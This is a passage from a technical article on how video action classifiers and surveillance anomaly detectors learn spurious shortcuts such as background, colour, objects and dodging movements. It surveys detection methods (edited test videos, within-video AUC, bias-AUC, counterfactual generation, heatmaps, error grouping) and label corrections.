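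The last column of the table gives results for unedited videos from Mimetics, a set of 713 that Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected by hand, in which people mime 50 of the Kinetics actions in places unrelated to the action. The scores are higher than on the swapped videos, probably because an unrelated room doesn't point to one particular wrong answer. But when Slow-Only had to choose from all 400 Kinetics actions, it recognised the action in only 6.3% of the videos.

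A mime often has no props either, so some of those failures may be due to a missing tennis racket rather than a missing court. The set is small, and someone has to find each video. It is mainly useful for checking the results from edited videos. Chung and colleagues found that models which did well on Mimetics also tended to identify the person's action in the swapped videos. This agreement would be unlikely if editing artefacts were driving the swap results.

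### Clothing, equipment and other cues on the person

Action-swap moves the whole person, including anything they are wearing, so a model that recognises swimming by the swimsuit would still pass. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a pair of tests designed to deal with this.

The SCUBA test keeps the moving person and replaces the background with a still image, which may be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. A model that relies on the background should do badly. The SCUFO test repeats a single frame of the SCUBA video, so the person doesn't move. Without movement or a meaningful background, a model can be right only by using the person's appearance, so a high score on SCUFO is a bad sign. The table gives the accuracy of two standard models on Kinetics footage.

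| Footage | TSM | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| New background, person moving (SCUBA) | 37.4% | 41.7% |
| New background, person frozen (SCUFO) | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| Right when moving and wrong when frozen | 22.8% | 25.9% |

Subtracting the last row from the SCUBA row shows that TSM recognised 14.6% of the videos both with and without movement. So for about two in five of the actions it got right on a new background, it didn't need the movement.

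Clothing and equipment may not explain all of that, because a frozen frame also shows posture. Somebody upside down on two hands is probably doing a cartwheel, and a model that infers this from the posture isn't using a shortcut. SCUFO can't show whether the model relied on the posture or on clothing such as a leotard.

Li and colleagues also tested Swin-T with conflicting cues by inserting a motionless person from another video into striped-background videos from a smaller dataset. Accuracy fell from 41.4% to 36.6%, though some of that drop may have occurred simply because a second figure gets in the way.

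The researchers checked more carefully than most that their edited videos were still recognisable. Paid workers watched a sample and said whether the moving part showed the labelled action, and a majority said yes for 85% of the Kinetics videos and 96% of those from another dataset. These results show that the action is still recognisable after editing, but they don't prove that people would score 85% on the models' task, because confirming a suggested action is easier than picking one out of 400.

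The ordinary test barely revealed these differences. When Li and colleagues compared eight ways of training the same models, accuracy varied by about two points on unedited videos and by more than 15 on edited ones.

### Inferring the action from the object

An object in someone's hands can also be a shortcut. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling which combinations of action and object a model saw in training, without editing any footage.

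One experiment used four movements (up, down, a push to the left and a push to the right) and four objects (a book, a remote control, a glass and a bottle). In the training videos, each movement always appeared with one particular object, with 40 videos per pair. The test videos showed the 12 combinations the model hadn't seen. The model still recognised the objects well, but its accuracy on the movements fell below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four.

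A model that had merely failed to learn the movements would score about 25%. To score lower, it has to be choosing the wrong movement systematically, and the obvious candidate is the one that went with the object in training. The same thing happened with a network that had no pretraining, so the habit didn't come from earlier data. (Nothing in the training labels said whether "up" referred to the movement or to the book. The experiment shows which of two equally good rules a network prefers.)

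Real datasets are less extreme, so Ahn and colleagues also measured the shortcut in a model trained on a large dataset with 161 verbs and 248 objects. They tested it on videos of verb-object combinations missing from the training data and counted how many of its wrong answers were combinations it had seen in training. The share rose from 53% early in training to 63% by the end. Only about 13% of the possible combinations appear anywhere in the dataset, so evenly spread mistakes would have landed on familiar ones far less often. Many of the other combinations make little sense, which explains some of the difference but not the rise during training.

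One test is to play a video backwards, which changes the action but keeps every object, person and wall the same. Opening a drawer, for example, becomes closing it. Ahn and colleagues compared the features that one leading model used to recognise verbs in forward and reversed videos. The similarity was 0.92, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. The model also confused folding with unfolding.

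In a shop, a customer who takes a shirt out of a bag and puts it back on the shelf makes roughly the same movements as a thief, but in reverse. A classifier that recognises only the shirt, the hand and the bag will give both the same score. A supplier could test for this in an afternoon on footage it already has.

Classifiers can also learn the order of events as a shortcut. Kim, Jung and Zhang (*Exploring Ordinal Bias in Action Recognition for Instructional Videos*, 2025) hid the second action of a common pair or shuffled the sequence, and found that models still tended to rely on the usual pairs.

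### Comparing frames from the same recording

All of the tests so far used everyday actions. The most direct evidence about surveillance footage comes from Abdulaziz and Bondarev's *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026). They examined models trained on UCF-Crime, keeping the footage and the models' scores the same and changing only which frames they compared.

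In symbols, the pooled AUC that most papers report is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-)$$

where *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the scores of a random anomalous frame and a random normal frame from anywhere in the test set. Within-video AUC makes the same comparison inside each recording and averages the results:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal V} \Pr(s_v^+ > s_v^-)$$

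The sum runs over the set 𝒱 of test videos that contain both kinds of frame, so the two kinds are compared within the same video, with the same camera, the same place and usually the same lighting.

The table shows five of the models. The last column replaces the original timings with averages across several annotators, which Liu and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Pooled AUC | Within-video AUC | Within-video AUC, averaged timings |
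|---|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE | 91.6% | 86.8% | 82.6% |
| DSANet | 89.4% | 69.8% | 75.6% |
| VadCLIP | 87.8% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| UR-DMU | 87.0% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| PEL | 86.8% | 75.4% | 73.1% |

Every model has a lower within-video AUC than pooled AUC. With the original timings, the ranking also changes, and DSANet falls from second by pooled AUC to fourth by within-video AUC. Abdulaziz and Bondarev treat such reversals as evidence that pooled AUC scores models on the wrong thing. The averaged timings in the last column weaken that case a little, because DSANet is second again. Disagreement about when incidents start and end evidently affects within-video AUC a good deal. With either set of timings, four of the five models still drop from the high eighties to the mid-seventies.

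Small differences in pooled AUC don't mean much. Abdulaziz and Bondarev resampled the 290 test videos 1,000 times and checked which differences between models held up. Among models built on the same VideoMAEv2 or CLIP features, none of the 18 pairs differed reliably in pooled AUC, but six did in within-video AUC. Papers on new methods often claim improvements of 0.4 or 0.5 points.

A high within-video AUC doesn't rule out a spurious rule. Suppose a classifier gives quiet daytime frames 0.1 and daytime fights 0.3, and gives quiet night frames 0.6 and night fights 0.8. It ranks fight frames above quiet frames within every recording, so its within-video AUC is 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it still flags every night frame and misses every daytime fight. A cue that comes and goes within a recording, such as passing headlights, can also raise a model's within-video AUC.

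### Scoring footage in which nothing happens

To find that kind of offset, Abdulaziz and Bondarev used bias-AUC. For a factor such as colour, they split the videos into two groups, average each video's scores over its normal frames, and calculate

$$b = \Pr(\bar s_{A} > \bar s_{B}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\bar s_{A} = \bar s_{B})$$

where the two averages belong to a random video from group A and a random video from group B. Suppose three colour videos average 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and two greyscale videos average 0.25 and 0.4. The colour video scores higher in one of the six pairs, so the bias-AUC is 0.17. Since nothing is happening in any of these frames, a model that ignores colour should come out near 0.5.

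The audit covers twelve factors. Six describe the recording: colour or greyscale, sharpness, one continuous view or several, the height of the camera, the width of the view and the amount of motion. The other six describe the content, including how many people are visible, whether the scene is indoors, whether a shop camera faces the shelves or the till, and whether the place is a home, a shop or a petrol station. Software measured sharpness and motion, and one annotator judged everything else, leaving out ambiguous videos.

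For colour, the bias-AUC ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 across the models. Values below 0.5 mean that greyscale footage, which in this dataset is mostly infrared or night-time recordings, scored higher. For sharpness, which the audit calls resolution, the range was 0.56 to 0.71, so quiet sharp footage scored higher than quiet blurred footage. The sharpness value stayed outside the range 0.45 to 0.55 for every model in every random redraw of the videos. Indoor footage tended to score higher than outdoor footage, and sparse scenes higher than crowded ones, but these effects were smaller. Only the width of the view made no practical difference.

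The invented rule "night means fight" has a fairly close counterpart in real models, but this doesn't prove that they respond to darkness or missing colour as such. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared different recordings, and the greyscale ones may differ from the colour ones in other ways, for instance by showing more back doors and car parks. Converting the colour videos to greyscale and scoring them again would answer part of the question with little work.

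The timing of the labels is another possible explanation. The normal frames include quiet stretches of videos that also contain an incident, and UCF-Crime's original annotators marked each incident with a narrow time range. If greyscale videos contain more incidents, some of their "normal" frames may show an aftermath that deserves a high score.

The source of the offset is also unclear. A minimal scorer trained on I3D features had a colour bias-AUC of 0.22, close to the 0.17 of GS-MoE, a much more complex model built on the same features. Abdulaziz and Bondarev conclude that the pretrained features largely determine the size of the effect. These results fit that conclusion, but every scorer also learned from the same UCF-Crime labels, which could explain why they are all biased in the same direction.

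### Why most of the bias cancels in pooled AUC

One might expect offsets this large to inflate the published scores. Mostly they don't. Abdulaziz and Bondarev divided the pairs behind pooled AUC into four types, according to which group each frame came from. For UR-DMU and colour, the results were:

| Anomalous frame | Normal frame | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 66.0% | 0.809 |
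| Greyscale | Greyscale | 3.3% | 0.780 |
| Greyscale | Colour | 19.6% | 0.898 |
| Colour | Greyscale | 11.1% | 0.623 |

The offset raises the scores of both greyscale incidents and quiet greyscale frames, which makes the comparisons in the third row easier and those in the fourth row harder. These effects largely cancel in the average. The average of the four rows, weighted by their shares, is 0.805. The unweighted average of the top two rows, where both frames are of the same kind, is 0.795, so the mixed comparisons add only about 0.01.

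Across all models and factors, the median size of this gap was 0.004. Colour was the main exception, with an average gain of 0.027 and a maximum of 0.069, for the model TEVAD. Both are large for a measure on which researchers compete over differences of 0.005.

Because of the cancellation, the factors in the audit other than colour contribute very little to the published pooled AUCs, so a model with an AUC of 87% didn't get there by measuring sharpness. The cancellation doesn't prevent errors once a model is installed, though. The fourth row means that a quiet greyscale frame outscored a colour frame of a real incident in about 38% of pairs. An operator who uses one threshold for every camera gets extra false alarms at night and extra missed events by day, and these don't offset each other. Separate thresholds for each camera would only partly help, because many cameras switch from colour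 to infrared at dusk.

The test also does not rule out that the models rely on cues outside the audit. Two videos that are both in colour can still differ in many other ways, so Abdulaziz and Bondarev recommend reporting within-video AUC as well.

### Skin colour, sex, age and dress

Control room operators relied heavily on age, race and clothing, but very few researchers have tested whether classifiers do the same. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) write in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* that nobody had analysed the fairness of action recognition across different human appearances.

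One study used simulation, because two actors never move in exactly the same way. The researchers' software animates an artificial person with recorded human movements and renders the same performance with seven skin textures, keeping the clothes, camera, lighting and background fixed. They did this for 20 everyday actions, with ten movements each. They dropped two of the five models they tried, because accuracy on artificial people was close to chance, and tested the other three, all trained on the Kinetics dataset.

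All three models changed some of their answers when only the figure's skin colour was different. In one case, a model labelled a lighter-skinned figure "cartwheeling" and a darker-skinned figure making the same movement "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. TC-CLIP, the most accurate model, changed its answers most often.

Băltărețu and colleagues then tested whether any pair of skin textures produced more changes than the others. Seven textures make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about one would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, nearly all the significant results disappeared. They found that the models were sensitive to skin texture, but found no firm evidence that the models treat one skin colour differently from the rest.

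Any change of answer must come from the skin texture, since nothing else differed. The test lacks a comparison with a harmless change of similar size, such as a different shirt. If a new shirt changed the answers just as often, the models would be fragile in general. The count of changed answers also leaves out what each answer changed to, which is what matters for surveillance, because mistaking dancing for fighting might do harm while mistaking it for juggling does not.

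Two other studies are less directly relevant. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports only small differences in action recognition by age, gender and skin type, but the models answered "standing" for 66% to 88% of the videos, which leaves little room for differences to appear. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight systems that detect pedestrians for self-driving cars. They had a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults, and on one set of night-time footage seven of the eight missed women significantly more often than men. These systems don't judge behaviour, but some surveillance systems have to detect a person before they can do so, and they can't raise an alarm about an attack on a child they haven't detected.

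None of these tests covers a classifier trained to flag fights or thefts, and none isolates the effect of clothing. The simulation method could do both by rendering the same recorded movement of a hand going into a bag twice, once with the person in a hooded top and once in a suit.

Somebody has to suspect a feature, such as a hooded top, before they can test for it. Băltărețu and colleagues rendered their figures in front of three backgrounds because they already expected the scenery to matter. They found that an autumn park made the models more likely to give answers such as golf, whatever the figure was doing. They would have missed this effect if they had used a single plain background and varied only the figures' skin.

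## Finding a rule that nobody suspected

An engineer is unlikely to test whether a classifier treats someone stepping backward as a sign of kicking, because the idea is odd and the classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, came across what looks like such a rule by making counterfactual videos, which are copies of real videos altered as little as possible to change the classifier's answer. The engineer chooses the new answer, software searches for an alteration that produces it, and the engineer watches the result to see what changed. Unlike action-swap or bias-AUC, this method doesn't require anyone to name a cue in advance.

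### Altering a video until the answer changes

Wang and colleagues trained a standard video network on the 60 acted behaviours of NTU RGB+D. They altered the network's input with Wan, a video generator that takes one picture and a block of random numbers, known as noise, and produces a short video that begins with that picture. The search changes only the noise, which changes how the video continues from the same picture. The person might wave in one video and sit down in another.

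The first stage reconstructs the original clip. The software generates a video, compares it with the original, and adjusts the noise to reduce the difference:

$$L_1 = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert_1$$

Here *z* and *ẑ* are the compressed forms of the original and generated videos, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. This stage keeps the later changes small. When Wang and colleagues turned a salute into a cheer without this stage, the actor stepped to the right before raising both arms. With it, the actor stayed in place and raised both arms.

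The second stage starts from that noise and adjusts it further to reduce

$$L_2 = -\log p_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{style}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen answer. At a probability of 0.02 the first term is 3.9, and at 0.98 it is only 0.02. The style term penalises changes in the mix of colours in each frame. It ignores where the colours are, so people can move freely but the picture as a whole should look the same.

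Changing the pixels directly would be easier, but it reveals little. When Wang and colleagues tried this on a classifier of facial expressions, faint noise changed its answer on every video but left the faces looking almost the same. The generator restricts the search to changes that resemble real movement. The method also worked on artificial videos of a shape moving up, down, left or right, where the right answer was known. The altered videos showed the shape moving in the new direction.

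### The kicking case

Wang and colleagues then altered videos until the action classifier labelled them "kicking". The altered videos consistently showed someone stepping backward, with no kick. The researchers checked the training videos labelled "kicking" and found that many showed two people, one kicking and the other stepping back to dodge. The label applied to the whole clip without identifying whose movement it described, so stepping back also predicted the label.

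No annotator had made a mistake, but a street classifier with the same rule could raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps back from the kerb, and miss a man kicking someone who is lying on the ground and can't step back.

The evidence for the rule is weak. It is a single qualitative finding, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many videos they altered or how many training videos include a dodge. The classifier was right on only 54.2% of its test videos, which is far better than guessing among 60 actions, but it may simply have been bad at recognising kicks. A backward step may also be easier to generate than a convincing kick. The altered videos suggest that a backward step can be enough for the classifier to answer "kicking", but they don't show that it would miss a kick without one.

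The method is also poorly suited to some of the shortcuts that matter most in surveillance. Every altered video starts from the original first frame and keeps its colours, so the search can hardly change day to night or a hooded top to a suit. It would probably never have found the rule "night means fight". The method is also slow. A four-second video takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor, so an average UCF-Crime video, which lasts four minutes, would take about 120 hours.

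### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's score. One way to make one, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units of each layer until every pixel *p* has a share *R*:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

If a clip scores 0.9 for "fighting" and the pixels of a street lamp account for 0.7 of that, an engineer has reason to investigate street lamps. In video, a heatmap can also show which moments mattered. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a clip of sit-ups whose heatmap concentrated on the upper body and the frames in which it rose and fell.

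*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known discovery made with heatmaps. The researchers studied an image classifier that recognised horses well. On some pictures, its heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

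Thousands of heatmaps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar ones. For the horse pictures it produced four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted the hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The grouping also showed that a second classifier was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips automatically added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

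Heatmaps have also exposed a shortcut in a video classifier. Breier and Onken (2019), in *Analysis of Video Feature Learning in Two-Stream CNNs*, trained a network to tell the hunting movements of young zebrafish from their other swimming. The fish's heads were fixed in a gel, and the heatmaps showed that the network was using the movement of the gel as well as the tail. Breier and Onken blanked out two corners of every frame and trained again. The best network trained before the change classified 96.7% of the test clips correctly, and the best one trained after it classified 96.3% correctly, so the test score gave almost no sign of the shortcut.

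That was an easy case because every fish was in the same position, so the researchers could average the heatmaps over all the videos, but street footage has no such fixed layout.

### Why a heatmap can mislead

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a shortcut that nobody has told them about. They trained classifiers on X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one category. They counted a classifier as relying on this cue if it assigned that category to other pictures more than 85% of the time when the cue was added to them. For comparison, they used normal classifiers that did so less than 10% of the time.

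When the researchers knew the cue and chose pictures containing it, heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes but didn't reliably reveal the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for normal classifiers, which didn't use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted cue:

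| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but people who hadn't been told about the cues didn't clearly reject the faulty classifiers with any of the explanations. Some of the doubt was indiscriminate, since the influential training pictures also lowered the rating of a normal classifier from 4 to 3.

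Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, then trained another program to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations. On networks it hadn't seen, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time using heatmaps and 80% to 89% using influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. But the program had learned from 70 networks known to rely on the same cue. An engineer looking for an unknown cue has no such examples, so the result shows that the information exists but offers less help in using it.

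A newer experiment casts doubt on what heatmaps measure. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. Only networks trained on the first version could use the watermark to predict the label, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted it.

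With five different heatmap methods, the watermark stood out for all the networks, whether or not it had predicted the label in training. If heatmaps showed what a network had learned, it should have stood out far more for the networks where it had predicted the label. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap highlighted that area, but its link to the label in training explained at most 3%. An ordinary edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

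Clark and colleagues included the heatmap method behind the horse discovery in their study. Their result makes that heatmap weaker evidence, but the conclusion about the source tag still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag and pasted it elsewhere. In surveillance footage, the likely distractions are a camera's time stamp, a shop sign or a bright lamp. A heatmap could highlight any of these whether or not the classifier uses them.

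### Grouping the errors

Another approach is to look for a pattern in the network's mistakes instead of examining its internals. The invented night classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 test clips in which fights tend to happen at night, as they do in its training footage. It misses 50 daytime fights and flags 50 quiet night scenes. Someone who watches the missed fights together could soon notice that they all happened during the day.

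Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated this kind of search. Their software first uses a pretrained model such as CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, *z*. It then sorts the pictures into groups that share an appearance, a correct label *y* and a classifier's answer *ŷ*, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

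The outer sum runs over the pictures and the inner sum over the groups *S*. A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to appearance. Finally, the software looks for the phrase that best matches how a group differs from the rest of its category. For the quiet night scenes, that phrase might be "dark street".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew which group the classifier handled badly. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On natural images, however, a much simpler method was better at finding groups that resulted from a coincidence in the training data. It sorted the pictures by their correct label and the classifier's answer. For surveillance footage, this means putting missed events in one pile and false alarms in another, which an operator can do without special software.

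The percentages are rough because the benchmark has faults. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that classifiers in the benchmark's published part did better than average on several of the groups they were supposed to handle badly.

All these searches depend on correct labels. If annotators also treated night as a sign of fighting when they labelled ambiguous scuffles, the night classifier agrees with them, and there are no errors to group. A cluster of wrong labels can also look like a failure of the classifier. Video-level labels aren't enough, so engineers need test footage labelled with when the behaviour occurs in each video. That footage also has to include fights by day or normal clips at night, because otherwise the night rule would make no errors.

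Some later methods begin with descriptions instead of groups. *HiBug2* (2025) first lists visual attributes that matter for the task, then searches for combinations of them on which the classifier makes many errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use a network that predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and derives its answer from those alone. Their software can change one concept at a time and measure the effect on the answer. They object that Domino takes its descriptions from a separate language model that has no connection to how the classifier reached its answer.

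Konforti and colleagues' method found an unexpected rule in a well-studied set of bird photographs, where waterbirds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The network was right about roughly 80% of land birds in front of water, although researchers normally blame the background for errors on this set. The method traced one group of errors to land birds that the network had misjudged as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, as were practically all of those in front of a lake. An engineer who tested only the background would have missed the part of the rule that depends on size.

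But somebody had to label the concepts first. If "steps backward" isn't on the list, the method can't name it.

None of these searches has been tested on surveillance footage as extensively as on photographs. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mostly cover whole-image classification and simplified spurious correlations.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it requires | What it can propose | What it is likely to miss |
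|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual videos | Access to the network, a generator adapted to the footage, a lot of computing | Movements that change the answer | Lighting, place, clothing |
| Grouped heatmaps | Access to the network, someone to interpret the groups | Cues in one part of the picture | Darkness, blur and other cues spread over the whole picture |
| Error groups (Domino) | The classifier's answers, correct labels, test footage with exceptions | Kinds of footage with many errors | Rules that the test footage never contradicts |
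| Named concepts (CB-SLICE) | Concept labels and a network built around them | Concepts, or combinations of them, behind the errors | Anything not on the list |

A council or shop that buys finished software usually can't inspect the network, so it has to look for patterns in groups of errors. A developer could also start there, since sorting errors takes little effort, and use counterfactual videos only for behaviours where a cue in the movement seems possible. With any method, someone still has to decide whether the cue is part of the behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that this is difficult without knowledge of the subject.

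### Confirming a proposed rule

People often draw the wrong conclusion from a convincing group of errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model was failing. The researchers then found new pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

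By that standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. A description that fitted nearly all the pictures in its group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs deliberately pick out failures. Twenty missed fights in the rain look like a pattern even if the classifier catches most fights in the rain. The three students who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

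Yang and colleagues had a similar experience when they collected their misleading cues. They started from 11,225 wrong answers by GPT-4o and asked the same model which of them a coincidence could explain. It proposed a cue for 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of those as plausible, but over a third of the 194 failed the final test on generated pictures, which left 124.

A proposed rule should predict errors that nobody has seen yet. If the kicking classifier responds to a person stepping back rather than to the kick, it should raise false alarms when someone steps back and nobody kicks, and miss kicks when the other person stays put. When most victims in the training videos dodge, the videos rarely show one movement without the other, so an engineer would have to film each movement separately, with the same actors in the same room.

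Suppose the engineer films 40 clips of each kind, and the classifier recognises 55% of ordinary kicking videos. The table gives invented figures for how many clips the classifier would label "kicking" under two explanations.

| Clip | It relies on the backward step | It recognises kicks, but poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Kick, other person steps back | 22 | 22 |
| Kick, other person stays put | 2 | 22 |
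| No kick, other person steps back | 22 | 2 |
| No kick, other person stays put | 2 | 2 |

The first and last rows are the same under both explanations, so an ordinary test set made up of such clips can't distinguish them. The middle rows differ so much between the explanations that 40 clips of each would be enough to tell them apart. A real classifier might well fall in between, with 12 in each of the middle rows, for example, which would suggest that it uses both movements.

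The engineer can run some checks without filming anything new. NTU RGB+D includes an action called "staggering", in which people may step backward although nobody kicks them, so the engineer can count how often the classifier mistakes it for kicking. Reversing a clip of someone stepping forward also produces a backward step. Erasing the kicker from a kicking video leaves only the dodge, although the editing may confuse the classifier.

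The engineer should also test rival explanations. The classifier might be responding to two people moving apart, in which case it would flag two friends parting after a chat but not one person stepping back alone. Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for such counter-evidence, because most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that suggested the idea. The engineer should also choose the clips before running the classifier on them, because backward steps picked from a list of false alarms will all have been flagged.

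## Correcting the labels and the choice of footage

Once engineers have confirmed that a classifier relies on a shortcut, they can change the labels, the footage or both. It makes sense to start with the labels, because any new footage will need them too. But better labels won't remove a shortcut that comes from the choice of clips, as in the night example, where every label was correct.

### Written definitions

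Some datasets leave the category to the annotator's judgement. *RWF-2000* (2019), a set of 2,000 surveillance clips from YouTube, counts "any form of subjectively identified violent activities" as violent. An annotator using that definition may label an unclear scuffle differently depending on whether it happens at midnight or at noon.

A definition based on visible acts, such as "one person strikes, kicks or throws another", leaves labellers less room for interpretation. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set explicit criteria for separating similar categories, such as fire, arson and burning, when they labelled 7,567 videos for *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think*. Such criteria fix vague definitions, but they can't supply a fact that the camera missed. Honest customers also put goods into bags, so software trained on the label "puts goods into a bag" can report the act, but a person still has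 to decide whether it was theft.

The choice of labelling rule can greatly change the labels. Jain, Dabouei and Xu (2024), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision*, had three annotators relabel the UCF-Crime test videos. In a shooting, they wanted frames of a person holding the gun and of the injured victim to count as well. The share of anomalous frames more than doubled, from 7.58% to 16.55%. Wani and colleagues also counted causes and aftermath, but their relabelling of the same dataset added only 39%. More annotators wouldn't settle which relabelling is right, because that depends on when the operator wants an alarm.

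### Doubt and disagreement

Letting labellers answer "unsure" reduces guessing. A labeller who can't tell whether two men are fighting or fooling around, but has to choose, will probably rely on what they expect at that place or hour. Engineers shouldn't simply discard the doubtful clips, though, because if most of them come from night cameras, discarding them changes the mix of day and night footage and can create a new coincidental pattern for the classifier to learn.

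Soft labels are a way to keep such clips. If three of five annotators answer "fighting", the clip gets the label 0.6 instead of 1. With the error measure from the first section, a score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.67 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.98. Training therefore pulls the score towards 0.6, whereas a majority label would pull it towards 1 despite the annotators' disagreement.

Having several annotators repairs accidental mistakes, because the others outvote a stray click. It doesn't remove a bias that they share. Suppose some ambiguous scuffles are equally rough by day and by night, but each annotator has a 40% chance of calling a daytime one "fighting" and a 70% chance of calling a night-time one "fighting". If they judge independently and the majority decides, the labels come out like this:

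| Annotators per clip | Day scuffles labelled "fighting" | Night scuffles labelled "fighting" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 3 | 35% | 78% | 43 points |
| 9 | 27% | 90% | 63 points |

When a majority vote decides the labels, adding annotators makes them more consistent but also more biased. Soft labels are better because the average gap stays at 30 points however many people take part, but they don't remove the bias.

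Gao and colleagues had at least three people independently mark when each incident started and ended. They combined the answers based on how much the intervals overlapped, and had annotators redo ambiguous cases. This should correct careless timings, but it discards the disagreement that soft labels would keep, and annotators who redo a case may choose the answer that fits an expectation they share.

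To reduce a bias that annotators share, engineers need to find annotators who don't share it or hide the cue that triggers it. They could even out the brightness of all clips before labelling, or show annotators only the moving skeletons of the people in the footage. Comparing those labels with labels for the original footage would give a rough measure of the bias, though brightening a clip can also reveal details that justify a different label.

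### Marking when and where

In the kicking example, the label covered both the person kicking and the person stepping back. A box around the kicker, drawn only for the moment of the kick, would limit the label to the kick itself. Landi and colleagues added such times and boxes to surveillance videos and used the boxes to train a detector, according to *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026).

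If labels mark when a fight happens, the quiet minutes before it can serve as normal examples from the same street in the same light. A box drawn around the fight excludes the street lamp and the bystander, but the image inside it is still dark if the fight happens at night, so a classifier could learn to treat darkness as a sign of fighting.

Full timings are slow to produce. *GlanceVAD* (2024) proposes marking a single frame in each incident, which takes little more time than a video-level label because the annotator has to watch the whole video either way. A marked frame should make multiple-instance learning less likely to pick out passing headlights instead of the fight. It is less clear whether it also reduces reliance on place, given the mixed results on the hard normal videos.

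### Finding wrong labels from the model's errors

Relabelling everything is expensive, so it would help to know which labels to check. Networks tend to learn typical, correctly labelled examples before odd or mislabelled ones. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, use this to search for mistakes. They train a network on one set of videos and save a copy after each pass through the data. Every copy then scores labelled frames from other videos, and the software averages the errors:

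$$\text{CSL}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \ell_e(x)$$

Here *E* is the number of saved copies, and ℓ is a copy's error on frame *x*, measured against the annotator's label. If three copies assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to the labelled category, the average error is 0.61. If they assign 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 2.30, and the frame goes near the top of the list for checking.

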